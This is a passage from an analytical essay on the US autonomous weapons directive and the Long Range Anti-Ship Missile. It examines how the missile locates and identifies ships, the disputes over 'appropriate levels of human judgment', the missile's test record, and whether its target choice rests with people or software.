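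The official position was between these two readings. At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Michael Meier said for the American delegation that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits the development of future systems" (*U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, 2016). *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) had likewise described the directive as adding requirements to the normal acquisition process. Scharre made the same point in Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), saying that the directive is "not a red light".

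The directive does not always require a human on the loop either. Duck of Minerva (2012), an international relations blog, pointed out within days that only "human-supervised" weapons had to let a person intervene during an attack. Other autonomous weapons need clear procedures for switching their functions on and off, but those procedures need not let an operator reach a weapon after launch. With approval from three officials, the military could field a weapon that no one could call back.

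### When a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous

For missiles that lock on after launch, semi-autonomous status depends on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the acquisition basket are ones an operator has selected. A simple calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose other ships are spread at random across the sea, with an average of λ ships per square kilometre, and the seeker can search an area A. The probability that none of those ships is in the basket is then:

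P = e^(−λA)

The table uses two search areas from the earlier example of a ship 300 kilometres away. The area is about 750 square kilometres without updates and about 50 square kilometres with a new position sent five minutes before arrival.

| Other shipping | Chance of no other ship in 750 km² | Chance of no other ship in 50 km² |
|---|---|---|
| One ship per 1,000 km² | 47% | 95% |
| One ship per 50 km² | Almost zero | 37% |

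In the busier sea, sending the update would have raised the probability that the target was the only ship in the basket from almost zero to 37%. Another ship was still more likely than not to be there, but if the crew could do no better, it had maximised the probability and the missile counted as semi-autonomous. It would not have counted if the directive had required a minimum probability, such as 95%.

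Better software would reduce the danger. If the seeker ignored nine out of ten of the other ships, the chance that the basket held no ship it might wrongly attack would rise from 37% to about 90%. But the condition for semi-autonomous status covers only tactics, techniques and procedures. A missile that attacks the first large echo and one that can recognise a particular class of destroyer could both meet that condition if their crews were equally careful.

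The label also depends on how the missile is used. Regional commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt uses unless the senior officials approve. A crew that fired a semi-autonomous missile into an area without selecting a ship or group of ships would therefore break the rule, even if the missile was unchanged.

### What counts as a specific target group

The 2012 directive did not define "specific target group," so an official could have argued that "enemy destroyers in this area" was specific enough. The examples people now quote (a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels) come from the 2023 version.

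Just Security describes a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm reaches it, a case that even the later examples do not settle. The commander did select a group, and a particular formation of tanks is one of the Pentagon's examples. But if each tank drives off at 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank there can probably recognise the model, but it is much less likely to know whether the tank belonged to the formation.

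The commander's choice arguably still covers each of the original tanks wherever it goes, but only if the drones can tell those tanks from others. Limiting the drones to the original search area would keep them from wandering, but it would turn the order into permission to attack any tank in that area, including tanks nobody selected. According to Just Security's article, searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment even with such a limit, and if the drones then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible.

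Other parts of the policy help only a little. The weapon has to finish within the time the commander intended, but the drones in this example might not be late. The government's ceasefire example shows that a significant change in the facts can make an authorised attack unintended. The break-up of a formation might be such a change, though neither the directive nor the 2018 paper says so. The problem may be less severe with warships. A navy has far fewer destroyers of one class than an army has tanks of one model, so recognising a ship's class narrows the possibilities much further.

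### Promises from Work, Selva and Kendall

The directive left these questions open, but senior officials made broader promises. In March 2016, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said at a Washington Post event, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." According to the Daily Herald, he allowed an exception for things that move faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". The directive also leaves out cyber operations and exempts electronic attacks on equipment.

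Aegis and Patriot are harder to reconcile with the promise, because both could already fire lethal missiles automatically. Missile defence could come under the same exception if Work meant cyber and electronic warfare only as examples, but if he meant them as the full list, the promise was untrue when he made it. Breaking Defense (2016) reported that he was less than direct when asked how the United States would counter an enemy willing to give robots lethal authority. He talked about the difference between assisting and enhancing human operators. Later that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told an audience that the Pentagon wanted autonomy to enhance human control and was not trying to build "Skynet", the machine intelligence in the Terminator films.

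General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the question of removing human control the "Terminator Conundrum", a name taken from the same films, according to *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He told a Senate committee in July 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. Like Work's promise, this statement expressed what senior leaders thought was right, and it went further than the directive.

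Frank Kendall was less reassuring. As the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, he was one of the three officials who would conduct any senior review. "Our policy is there has to be meaningful human control over lethal systems," he said in August 2016 (Breaking Defense, 2016). He admitted that this was not easy to define, and gave the example of a missile with a smart seeker sent to search a few hundred square metres. He also feared that enemies would use comparable autonomy more ruthlessly, and that American restraint might become a fundamental disadvantage.

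Kendall, one of the directive's main administrators, had described the policy in words that it does not contain. His standard also differed from the one the US delegation had given at the UN talks four months earlier, when Meier said that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand and that the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### The dispute over "appropriate"

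Human Rights Watch objected in 2013 that it was unclear what an appropriate level of judgment was. It asked whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. It accepted that the term was hard to define at that stage, but thought the department would have to define the term if it pursued more autonomy. In 2023 it made the same complaint about the reissued directive and added that the policy did not make clear who would decide what was appropriate.

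The government replied that the vagueness was deliberate. According to Meier, people affect what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only when they decide to attack. Software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders all make choices that limit what the weapon can do, so a rule covering only the last few seconds before an attack would miss most of those choices. The United States argued in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment could suit every weapon, every type of warfare or every function within one weapon. Phalanx can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be more appropriate for it.

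The same paper distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. Automation can give people more time to think by taking over basic tasks. The paper's example of useful automation is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground, as the pilot would want, and returns control once the danger has passed.

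The button example is the strongest part of the reply because it describes a real danger. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, but they had about a minute and little information of their own. The launch would still have satisfied a rule that required only human approval. The two sides are closer on this point than their wording suggests. Human Rights Watch answers that "control" should include both the mental judgment and the physical act, so pressing a button without thinking would not be enough.

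Their disagreement over a minimum level of judgment is more serious. The government showed why one level would not suit every weapon, but it never named a minimum, which even a flexible standard can have. An observer at the 2016 talks, writing for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, noted that it was unclear how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed. Meier's complaint that "meaningful human control" is subjective applies just as well to "appropriate". The question about one operator and a dozen weapons still had no answer.

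Some of the government's examples suggest that the limit, if there is one, is low. The 2018 paper describes the standard as reflecting "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. It says that autonomous functions will become more appropriate than manual control in more situations as engineers improve them. It also approves of a radar-hunting missile and an artillery shell that sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. The government argues that this doesn't delegate a decision to a machine, because the people using the weapon made the decision when they fired it. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) went further and listed, as one use of autonomy, selecting specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

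The two sides also disagree about who answers for a mistake. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the UN talks that it would be legally difficult, and often unfair, to hold a person responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. The United States replied in its paper that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so the people who decide to use a weapon remain responsible for it. This identifies whom to blame in principle, but doesn't address whether blaming them is fair, which depends on whether they could have foreseen what the weapon would do. To prevent mistakes, the United States proposed better training and adherence to procedures, and said operator error was often the cause of the Patriot shootdowns. John Hawley, who studied those shootdowns for the Army, thought the errors came largely from how the Army had trained its crews.

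Dan Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, expected the standard to fail for another reason. He argued that as autonomous technology got faster and the pressure to gain a military advantage grew with it, "appropriate levels of human judgment" would become ineffective and irrelevant. He also thought the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was becoming "a distinction without a difference". That has clearly been true of some missiles' hardware, but it is less true of their use, because a crew that selects a particular ship makes a choice that a crew firing into an area does not.

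### The 2019 statement on senior review

In early 2019 the Army advertised for technology that would let its combat vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could manually. After headlines about killing machines, the Army added a paragraph to the notice promising to follow Directive 3000.09. The project did not change, and the Army insisted that a person would always make the final decision to fire.

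When Breaking Defense asked about the policy that March, more than six years after the directive was issued, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith corrected the reporter for using the phrase "human in the loop", because the directive does not contain it. She then said, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

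Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that Smith's statement had at least two possible meanings. Perhaps no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethal force to need a review. Or the deputy secretary may have waived the review for one or more weapons, which would then not have been "required" to undergo it. There is no public evidence of a waiver.

Even under the first meaning, some weapons could have been close to counting as autonomous. Anti-ship missiles that choose between several ships could avoid review if officials classed them as semi-autonomous, and the services made the first judgment about their own weapons. Smith's statement therefore shows how the department had classified its weapons, but an outsider might have classified them differently. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that other countries would rely on such statements, and suggested that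 they might instead judge American programmes by what the machines could become.

The military could also run experiments without review, because the first approval is due only before formal development. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, said that it did not cover the science and technology phase, which includes early prototypes and field trials. So the military could build and test an experimental weapon that selected its own targets before the three officials had to consider it. Sea Hunter, the crewless ship built to follow submarines, was still at that stage in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. It would have been outside the review even if it had carried weapons.

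## How the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile finds and identifies a ship

LRASM began as an experiment too. In 2008 the US Pacific Fleet issued an urgent request for a better anti-ship weapon, and U.S. Navy budget papers describe a gap in long-range anti-ship missiles to be filled by 2018. The Navy's standard anti-ship missile, Harpoon, dated from 1977. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research began a demonstration project in 2009, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. According to DARPA's project summary, *LRASM*, the project ended with two successful test flights in 2013, and the missile became a formal Navy programme in February 2014.

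Modern air defences force an attacking aircraft to launch from far away, which gives the target time to move while the missile is in the air. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) explained that hitting a particular warship from a safe distance might take several missiles, or help from radar aircraft and GPS satellites that "may not always be available". An enemy can jam satellite signals and data links, and shoot down or drive off spotting aircraft. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had similarly lacked target information in the 1980s.

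DARPA's solution was to move more of the searching and identifying into the missile. NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, says in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that the missile "reduces dependency" on spotting platforms, data links and GPS, and can find specific targets from "less-precise target cueing data". The trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics goes further in *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* (2025), saying the missile can acquire a target without intelligence, GPS or data links. That can only be true of the last part of a flight, because the missile needs some information to reach the right part of the ocean.

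Lockheed Martin built LRASM from the JASSM-ER, a stealthy cruise missile for attacking targets on land, and kept its 1,000-pound (450-kilogram) warhead. The company mainly added sensors for searching and homing, which the missile needs because ships can move.

### One flight in order

The best official account of an LRASM flight is one sentence in the fiscal year 2018 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. DOT&E wrote that the missile flies to an "initial point", uses its onboard sensors to locate and identify the target, and guides itself to "the selected aimpoint". Test announcements, the manufacturers and the trade press provide more detail, of varying reliability.

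| Step | Set by people | Computed on board | Who describes it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data | Loaded before launch | Nothing yet | Officials, in outline |
| Cruise | Route to the initial point | Steering, with GPS | Officials |
| Updates | New target information sent by data link | Change of course | Test announcement |
| Radio search | Stored descriptions of possible targets | Detection and location of ships' transmitters | Officials and manufacturer |
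| Route changes | Not public | Path around threats | Trade press |
| Approach | Not public | Descent to just above the sea | Trade press |
| Infrared matching | Stored descriptions of possible targets | Comparison with the camera's image | Trade press (officials confirm the sensor) |
| Aim point | Planned point on the ship, at least in tests | Steering to that point | Officials and test announcements |
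| Impact | Fuze settings not public | Fuze sets off the warhead | Officials |

The target data would show most clearly what a person had chosen, but officials have not published their contents. The Department of Defense's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare Increment 1 (Long Range Anti-Ship Missile)* (2019), a progress report on the programme, says LRASM will conduct "pre-planned and variable strikes" against heavily defended warships. It doesn't explain "variable", which could mean an aircrew can change the target during its mission or the missile adapts to what it finds. At minimum, the missile needs a search area and some description of what to look for.

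LRASM then cruises to the initial point using a jam-resistant GPS receiver. In the first 2013 test, it followed a pre-planned route for about half the distance before switching to autonomous guidance. In the second, the B-1B bomber sent the missile target updates before the switch, and the missile then found and verified the target by itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If jamming cuts the link, the missile has to work from the last position it received.

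Next, the missile listens for radar signals. The frequency, length and spacing of a warship's radar pulses can reveal the type of radar and therefore, often, the type of ship. BAE Systems (2013), which makes LRASM's radio-frequency sensor, said the sensor detects targets "within a complex signal environment" and calculates their locations for the missile's control unit. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes the sensor as passive, so it picks up signals without sending any. This makes the missile harder to notice, but the sensor can't measure distance by timing an echo, as a radar does.

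A passive sensor can instead take the bearing of a transmitter from two places and work out where the lines cross. None of the public accounts says whether LRASM uses this method, but the geometry shows what any such sensor has to overcome. If the missile flies a distance b across the line to the ship, the ship is R away, and the error in the angle between the two bearings is δθ (in radians), the error in distance is roughly:

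δR ≈ R²δθ / b

If the missile flies 10 kilometres sideways and measures a ship's direction with an error of one degree, its distance estimate for a ship 60 kilometres away is uncertain by about 6 kilometres. At 30 kilometres, the uncertainty is only about 1.6 kilometres. The missile can therefore measure a ship's direction well before it can estimate the distance accurately, and two ships on nearly the same bearing may be hard to separate until the missile gets closer.

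The missile's height also affects how far away it can detect a ship's radar. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, LRASM flies towards its target at medium altitude and then drops close to the sea. Using the horizon formula applied earlier to ships' radars, a missile at 3,000 metres could pick up a radar 20 metres above the water from about 244 kilometres away, but at 5 metres the range falls to 28 kilometres. Descending helps the missile avoid detection but also prevents it from detecting distant ships, so it needs to have largely identified its target by then.

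The magazine also says that LRASM uses the emissions it has identified to plan its path of attack. For example, it might take a longer route to avoid an escort's air defence radar. NAVAIR's description does not mention such route changes, and it isn't public whether planners can limit them. A detour gives the target more time to move and may bring the missile in from an angle at which the ship looks different.

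During the approach, the missile can compare the signals it detected earlier with infrared images. DOT&E confirms that an infrared sensor supports guidance and targeting, and an earlier edition of its report says the Navy tested the infrared seeker on a helicopter in fiscal year 2016. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the seeker automatically matches images of scenes and targets. Such software generally picks out a ship's outline and hot spots, such as its funnels, and compares them with a stored description of a ship seen from the same direction.

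The missile's camera gets a clear image of a ship only late in the approach. A destroyer 150 metres long, seen from the side at 10 kilometres, takes up less than one degree of the camera's view. At 2 kilometres it takes up more than four degrees, but a missile flying at 500 knots would then be eight seconds from impact. If the ship turns out to be the wrong one, the missile has little time to turn away and almost none to look for another.

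The image also lets the missile hit a particular part of the ship. In the first 2013 test, it struck "the desired location", and in the second, it struck the planned impact point. DOT&E says analysts studied how the warhead's damage would depend on where it hit. Choosing a good aim point therefore depends on knowing the ship's layout, and so its class. It is unclear from the test announcements and DOT&E's report whether, in combat, a person would choose the point for each attack or the software would take it from a stored description of the class.

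Little more than this is public. The Department of Defense put the missile's performance figures in a classified annex. DOT&E reported problems in simulating the radio-frequency sensor and wrote, "Further details are classified." Outsiders don't know how closely a ship has to match its stored description before LRASM attacks it, or what the missile does if nothing matches.

### When the missile's classification decides

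Some LRASM attacks depend more on the missile's software than others. If an aircraft launches LRASM at a ship 200 nautical miles away, just within the range Lockheed Martin gives for the missile, the flight lasts 24 minutes at 500 knots. A ship capable of 30 knots can move 12 nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square nautical miles (π × 12²).

Suppose there are 5 neutral ships for every 1,000 square nautical miles, spread at random. The circle would contain about 2.3 of them on average. By the formula used earlier for the acquisition basket, the chance that it contains none is about 10%. The table shows how that chance changes when the missile has better or worse information.

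| Last position the missile received | Area where the ship could be (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes old | 450 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 12 minutes old | 113 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 5 minutes old | 20 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 5 minutes old, but wrong by up to 5 nautical miles | 177 | 0.9 | 41% |

With an accurate update five minutes before arrival, even a missile that could not tell one ship from another would have a 91% chance of finding only its target in the circle. The officer or aircraft that supplied the position has already mostly separated the target from other ships, and the missile's classification serves as a check.

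Without the update, the same officer has ordered an attack on the same ship, but there are probably other ships in the circle. The missile has to tell them apart, so its classification now decides whether the officer's choice is carried out. If the software wrongly accepts a fraction q of neutral ships as the target, the chance that it accepts none of them is:

P = e^(−λAq)

Here λ is the number of neutral ships per square nautical mile and A is the area. Without an update, the area is 23 times as large, so q has to be 1/23 to bring the chance back to 91%. This means the software has to reject about 22 of every 23 neutral ships to match the result of having an update but no recognition.

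A missile flying twice as fast would arrive in 12 minutes, which would cut the area the target could be in to a quarter and raise the chance of finding no neutral ship there to 57%. DARPA originally planned a supersonic version of LRASM as well, but cancelled it in January 2012. Keeping only the slower, stealthier missile made recognition more important.

The example assumes that the ship sails at full speed, but a captain who doesn't know a missile is coming has no reason to, and a slower ship would make the area smaller. Merchant ships tend to follow the same routes, so the circle might hold none or a dozen. The calculation also leaves out other enemy ships. BAE Systems says it designed the sensor for attacks "within a group of enemy ships", where the missile may have to pick one warship out of several. Hitting the wrong warship would be a military failure, but much less serious than hitting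 a ferry.

### How recognition can fail

A decoy is the most direct way to fool the missile. An enemy could put a transmitter that copies a destroyer's radar on a small boat, or use flares and other heat sources to confuse an infrared camera. Having two kinds of sensor helps, because a small boat that transmits a destroyer's radar signal still doesn't look like a destroyer. But the software needs a rule for cases where the sensors disagree. Requiring both to match lets a warship escape by preventing either match, while accepting a single match means a decoy has to fool only one sensor.

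A warship can also switch off its military radars. If it kept using a commercial navigation radar like those on merchant ships, a passive sensor might mistake it for one of them. Without its military radars, the ship would have a harder time detecting the missile. The missile's infrared camera might still recognise the ship's shape, but only if the missile came close enough.

Ships of one class may be almost identical, so the camera's infrared image might show that a ship is the right type but not that it is the particular ship an officer chose. Shipyards also sell the same design to different countries. Greece and Turkey, for example, both operate frigates of the German MEKO 200 family. In a war against a country with such frigates, a neutral frigate nearby could have a very similar outline. The missile might be able to tell the two apart by differences in their radar equipment, provided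 that both ships were transmitting and the missile's library was up to date.

That library, which DOT&E calls a "threat target library", can be wrong or incomplete. A navy may launch a new class, or fit an old ship with a different mast and radar, after programmers have written the stored description. Software that always picks the closest match will then misidentify an unfamiliar ship. Requiring a minimum level of similarity avoids some of these errors, but if the requirement is too strict, the missile will ignore real targets that look slightly unusual. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado jet coming in to land.

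Poor target data can cause an error even when the software usually works well. Suppose the software mistakes 5% of neutral ships for the destroyer, and the destroyer is not in the circle when the missile arrives, perhaps because it has left or because the original report gave the wrong position. The circle still contains 2.3 neutral ships on average, so the chance that the missile accepts at least one of them as the destroyer is about 11%. The missile can work with less precise data, which the Navy presents as an advantage, but this makes long-range attacks possible in the cases where this risk is greatest.

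Tests can measure how often such errors occur only if there are enough flights. DOT&E counted six flight events in fiscal year 2018, in which the services launched eight missiles. If missiles picked the wrong ship in one flight out of ten, there would still be a 43% chance of seeing no mistakes in eight flights. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in a hundred would take about 300 flights without a wrong choice. The Navy will not fire that many missiles in tests, so it relies heavily on simulation.

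In 2018, DOT&E reported difficulty modelling the radio-frequency sensor correctly in the simulation, which matters because that sensor makes the first identification. Two years later, DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* reported that the simulation still lacked full accreditation, meaning official confirmation that it was accurate enough to rely on. It also said that tests of the missile's first version had "limited operational realism" and had produced multiple hardware and software failures.

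The Department of Defense's progress report from December 2019 said there were "no significant software-related issues". That could be consistent with the failures DOT&E reported if the programme's managers had fixed them or thought them minor, but DOT&E wrote that the Navy was still addressing them. DOT&E's public summary doesn't say whether any of the failures involved identifying ships. Its report for 2024 found that the next version could hit its target "under the benign conditions used", but that there was too little data to judge how well it would work in combat. The published tests therefore don't show how LRASM would deal with decoys, jamming and crowded water.

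### New versions and the word "AI"

The first version, LRASM 1.0, was ready for use on the Air Force's B-1B bomber in December 2018 and on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter in November 2019. The Navy fielded LRASM 1.1 in November 2023, before its dedicated operational tests. The Department of Defense had described 1.1 as an upgrade for range, communications and survivability that would also replace outdated parts. The department's test office, DOT&E, listed better targeting as a further improvement.

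The Navy began developing another version, C-3, in fiscal year 2022. It first planned for C-3 to attack land targets, but DOT&E's report for 2023 says the programme dropped that plan to concentrate on ships. DOT&E lists three improvements: longer range, an updated target library, and a data link that works beyond the line of sight. HigherGov, a company that summarises government budget documents, also lists better survivability and new mission-planning software. None of these descriptions mentions artificial intelligence.

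The trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) that C-3 introduces machine learning and "advanced artificial intelligence" to plan missions, distinguish targets and coordinate attacks. The article covers a $48.1 million Navy order for engineering work on C-3, but it doesn't attribute the claims about AI to the Navy. Much of its explanation is about what AI can do for missiles in general. The headline also credits AI with doubling the range, which better routes could hardly achieve, though they might save some fuel.

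The same magazine's article on the Air Force order uses "AI" for software that combines data from LRASM's sensors to find enemy ships and avoid neutral ones. This software could be a program that checks signals against a table, or a neural network trained on thousands of images of ships. A table is easier to test because engineers can check each entry, while a trained network might recognise a ship from an unfamiliar angle but make mistakes that are harder to predict. Officials haven't said whether either version of the missile uses machine learning, so it remains possible, but the public evidence for it is weak.

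Sources also use different names for the versions. The magazine gives ranges of 200 to 300 miles for C-1, 580 for C-2 and nearly 1,000 for C-3. DOT&E lists only 1.0, 1.1 and C-3. The name C-1 also appears in the Department of Defense's *Exhibit MYP-1, Multiyear Procurement Criteria* (2023), a Navy budget document. HigherGov says fiscal year 2026 was the last year the Navy planned to buy C-1. The official descriptions of C-3 say only that it flies further.

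If the magazine's figure for C-3 is about right, the new data link may matter more than any change to the recognition software. At 500 knots, a missile takes about 104 minutes to fly 1,000 statute miles. By then, a 30-knot ship could be anywhere in about 8,500 square nautical miles, which would contain more than 40 neutral ships at the density used earlier. An accurate position sent five minutes before arrival would reduce the area back to 20 square nautical miles, however far the missile had flown. A link that reaches beyond the horizon makes such an update possible, but an enemy may be able to jam it, and someone still has to find the ship.

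The Navy planned to have C-3 ready for early use between July and September 2026, after expanding the work and missing an earlier date. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) still gave that schedule in June. The Pentagon intends C-3 to fill the gap until a separate programme produces a missile ready for early use, which it expects in fiscal year 2029.

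More aircraft are getting LRASM. The first phase of flight trials on the F-35C ended in April 2026, and the missile is also being added to the P-8A patrol aircraft. According to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Navy Plans Ship-Killing Missiles For B-52 Fleet*, a B-2 bomber hit a decommissioned ship with an LRASM in June 2026, and NAVAIR announced in October that it would work with Lockheed Martin to add the missile to the B-52. That work includes updating the missile's software.

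Such updates can change what LRASM recognises without changing the missile's appearance. Naval Today's *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* (2026) reported in November that BAE Systems had improved the radio-frequency sensor through new software, with extensive testing but no hardware changes. The 2012 directive requires new tests after software changes for this reason. Two missiles from the same production line could identify the same ship differently if one had older software or an older library.

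## Who chooses the target in a Long Range Anti-Ship Missile attack

The best-known evidence that LRASM selects its own targets is John Markoff's report that a prototype "decided which of three ships to attack" in 2013. DARPA flew two prototypes that year, one in August and one in November. His account fits the November test better, because he wrote that the launch took place in the fall and the New York Times published his article exactly a year after that test.

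### The two tests of 2013

On 27 August 2013, a B-1B bomber released the missile's first prototype over the Point Mugu range off California. DARPA mainly wanted to test the missile's flight, sensors and other subsystems, and described hitting a ship as going beyond those objectives. The target was a moving, unmanned 260-foot ship, the warhead was inert, and an F/A-18 fighter followed the missile. Lockheed Martin (2013) said the missile "positively identified" the target before hitting it. Neither DARPA's account nor Lockheed Martin's mentions any other ship.

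The second test, on 12 November, again used a moving 260-foot ship and an inert warhead, according to DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013). Lockheed Martin said the missile received target updates by data link, then identified the ship with its own sensors and hit it. Neither DARPA nor the company mentioned the three ships that Markoff reported. That detail is plausible because Lockheed Martin was advertising the missile's ability to find "specific targets within a group of ships", which a test with one ship could not have shown.

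The missile probably recognised a ship that people had already chosen. There would have been little reason to send it updates about a target if it was free to attack any of the three ships. The public accounts don't say whether the crew had also loaded a description of the ship, or how much the other two looked like it.

The test is also weak evidence of how well the missile could pick the right ship. A missile that picked one of three ships at random would hit the right one a third of the time. Three successes in a row would be much more convincing, since random choice would produce them only one time in 27. Engineers could learn more from the missile's recorded data, but outsiders know only that it hit.

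### From prototype to service

A third prototype flew on 4 February 2015 to test low-altitude flight and obstacle avoidance (DARPA, 2015). Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile Completes Flight Test* reports that the missile received target updates during the flight. Near the end, it detected, tracked and avoided an object that the testers had put in its path, according to the official release quoted in The National Interest's *The U.S. Just Tested a Stealthy Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile*. The missile was adjusting its own flight path, which doesn't show that it could choose what to attack.

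The Navy's first launch of the missile from a B-1B, on 17 August 2017, is more relevant. NAVAIR's *Navy completes first LRASM free flight from B-1B Lancer* called it the first end-to-end test of the missile's functions and said the missile identified its moving target "from among" others and hit it. In a later test, according to the naval magazine Seapower, a B-1B released two missiles together, and both identified and hit "the intended target". That phrase also suggests that people had chosen the ship beforehand.

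DOT&E's annual reports give a fuller and less flattering record than the announcements. The table combines both, but leaves out one fiscal year 2023 test event for which DOT&E gives no number of missiles.

| Date | Launch aircraft | Missiles | What the public accounts report |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | B-1B | 1 | Hit a moving ship |
| November 2013 | B-1B | 1 | Hit a moving ship, one of three according to Markoff |
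| February 2015 | B-1B | 1 | Avoided an obstacle |
| August 2017 | B-1B | 1 | Hit a moving target from among others |
| Fiscal year 2018 | B-1B | 8, in six flights | Engaged the target ship "with limitations" |
| Fiscal year 2019 | F/A-18F | 4, in three flights | Partly successful, with two hardware failures |
| September 2020 | Not given | 1 | Live firing in the Valiant Shield exercise |
| August and September 2022 | F/A-18E/F | 3 | Inert missiles fired at moving, unmanned ships |
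| March 2024 | F/A-18F | 4, in one salvo | Hit a moving ship in "benign" conditions |
| July 2024 | F/A-18F | 1 | Instruments failed to collect the data on damage |
| March 2025 | F/A-18E/F | 7, in one salvo | Engaged a moving ship, with results classified |

This comes to about 30 missiles in twelve years. The total is approximate because DOT&E's figure for 2018 may include the August 2017 launch.

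The fiscal year 2018 and 2019 test flights took place before the missile entered service on each aircraft, and DOT&E called the results of both series "partially successful". It reported that the programme had dealt with the two hardware failures in the F/A-18 tests, but that none of those flights had taken place in a realistic operational environment.

After the missile was fielded, DOT&E kept asking for harder tests. In its report for 2021, it wrote that targeting algorithms would probably affect the missile's performance more than anything else. But a year later, it reported that the Navy had dropped simulation from its assessment of LRASM 1.1 because there had been too few live flights to show that the simulation was accurate. Neither live flights nor simulation was therefore testing the algorithms adequately, but the Navy decided to field the new version anyway.

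### What the salvos tested

In March 2024, F/A-18Fs launched four missiles at one moving ship. Lockheed Martin said the test met all its objectives. New Atlas' *Four long-range anti-ship missiles team up in historic test* says the missiles flew with "minimal human guidance", but most of the article describes an imaginary battle in which missiles cut off from their commanders exchange information, avoid unexpected enemies and select the weakest points in a fleet's defences. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Devastating New Stealth Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* says the Navy was probably testing the missiles' ability to work as a swarm.

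DOT&E's account gives little support to either description. DOT&E says the designers intended LRASM to operate alone or in a salvo, but missiles can fly in a salvo without coordinating. The test had only one target ship, so it couldn't have shown how the missiles would choose between several enemy ships, though it could have shown whether four missiles could reach the same ship without getting in each other's way.

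The Navy launched seven missiles at one moving ship in March 2025. DOT&E called this test more realistic and more demanding than the earlier ones in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and said it would describe the results in a classified report.

Seven missiles sound like a large test by LRASM's standards, but they provide less evidence about recognition than seven separate flights would. They carry similar software and meet the same ship in the same weather, so an error that affects one missile may affect them all. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the missiles' results are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. A salvo of n missiles is then worth about this many independent tests:

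n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the missiles' errors (ρ) is 0.5, seven missiles count as only 1.75 independent tests. Nobody has published the real correlation, but it would probably be high if a gap in the target library caused the mistake.

### Fielding and purchases by 2026

LRASM began as an urgent purchase of "a limited number of air-launched missiles" and has since become an Acquisition Category IC programme, a Pentagon category for its largest projects. In its annual report of March 2026, DOT&E said that all missiles of the original AGM-158C type now have the 1.1 upgrade. DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether LRASM 1.1 was effective in combat. It planned to finish its classified assessment in fiscal year 2026, more than two years after the Navy began using that version. The Navy still needed a successful live-warhead test to replace the one in July 2024.

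New Atlas lists Australia as a user of the missile alongside the US Navy and Air Force. The Debrief also mentions tests from a ship's vertical launcher, held at a desert range in 2013. However, the programme DOT&E describes is for air-launched missiles only.

DOT&E's reports describe tests and exercises but no use of LRASM in combat, so the public evidence on how the missile selects a ship comes from tests and descriptions of its design. The reports are only weak evidence that no one has fired the missile in war, because they are not a record of military operations.

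### From "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous"

In September 2013 DARPA said the programme aimed to develop "an autonomous, precision-guided anti-ship standoff missile". Two months later Lockheed Martin used the same phrase for the missile it had just tested. DARPA later described LRASM as "semi-autonomous" on its project page. The word appears in a copy of the page archived in November 2016, but the text is probably older, since it mentions the February 2015 test and describes a transfer to the Navy in fiscal year 2016 as still to come.

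The Pentagon had adopted the new label before then. In December 2013, Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, asked officials at a DARPA robotics competition whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon system, and they didn't answer. Gubrud (2015) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Markoff later obtained confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

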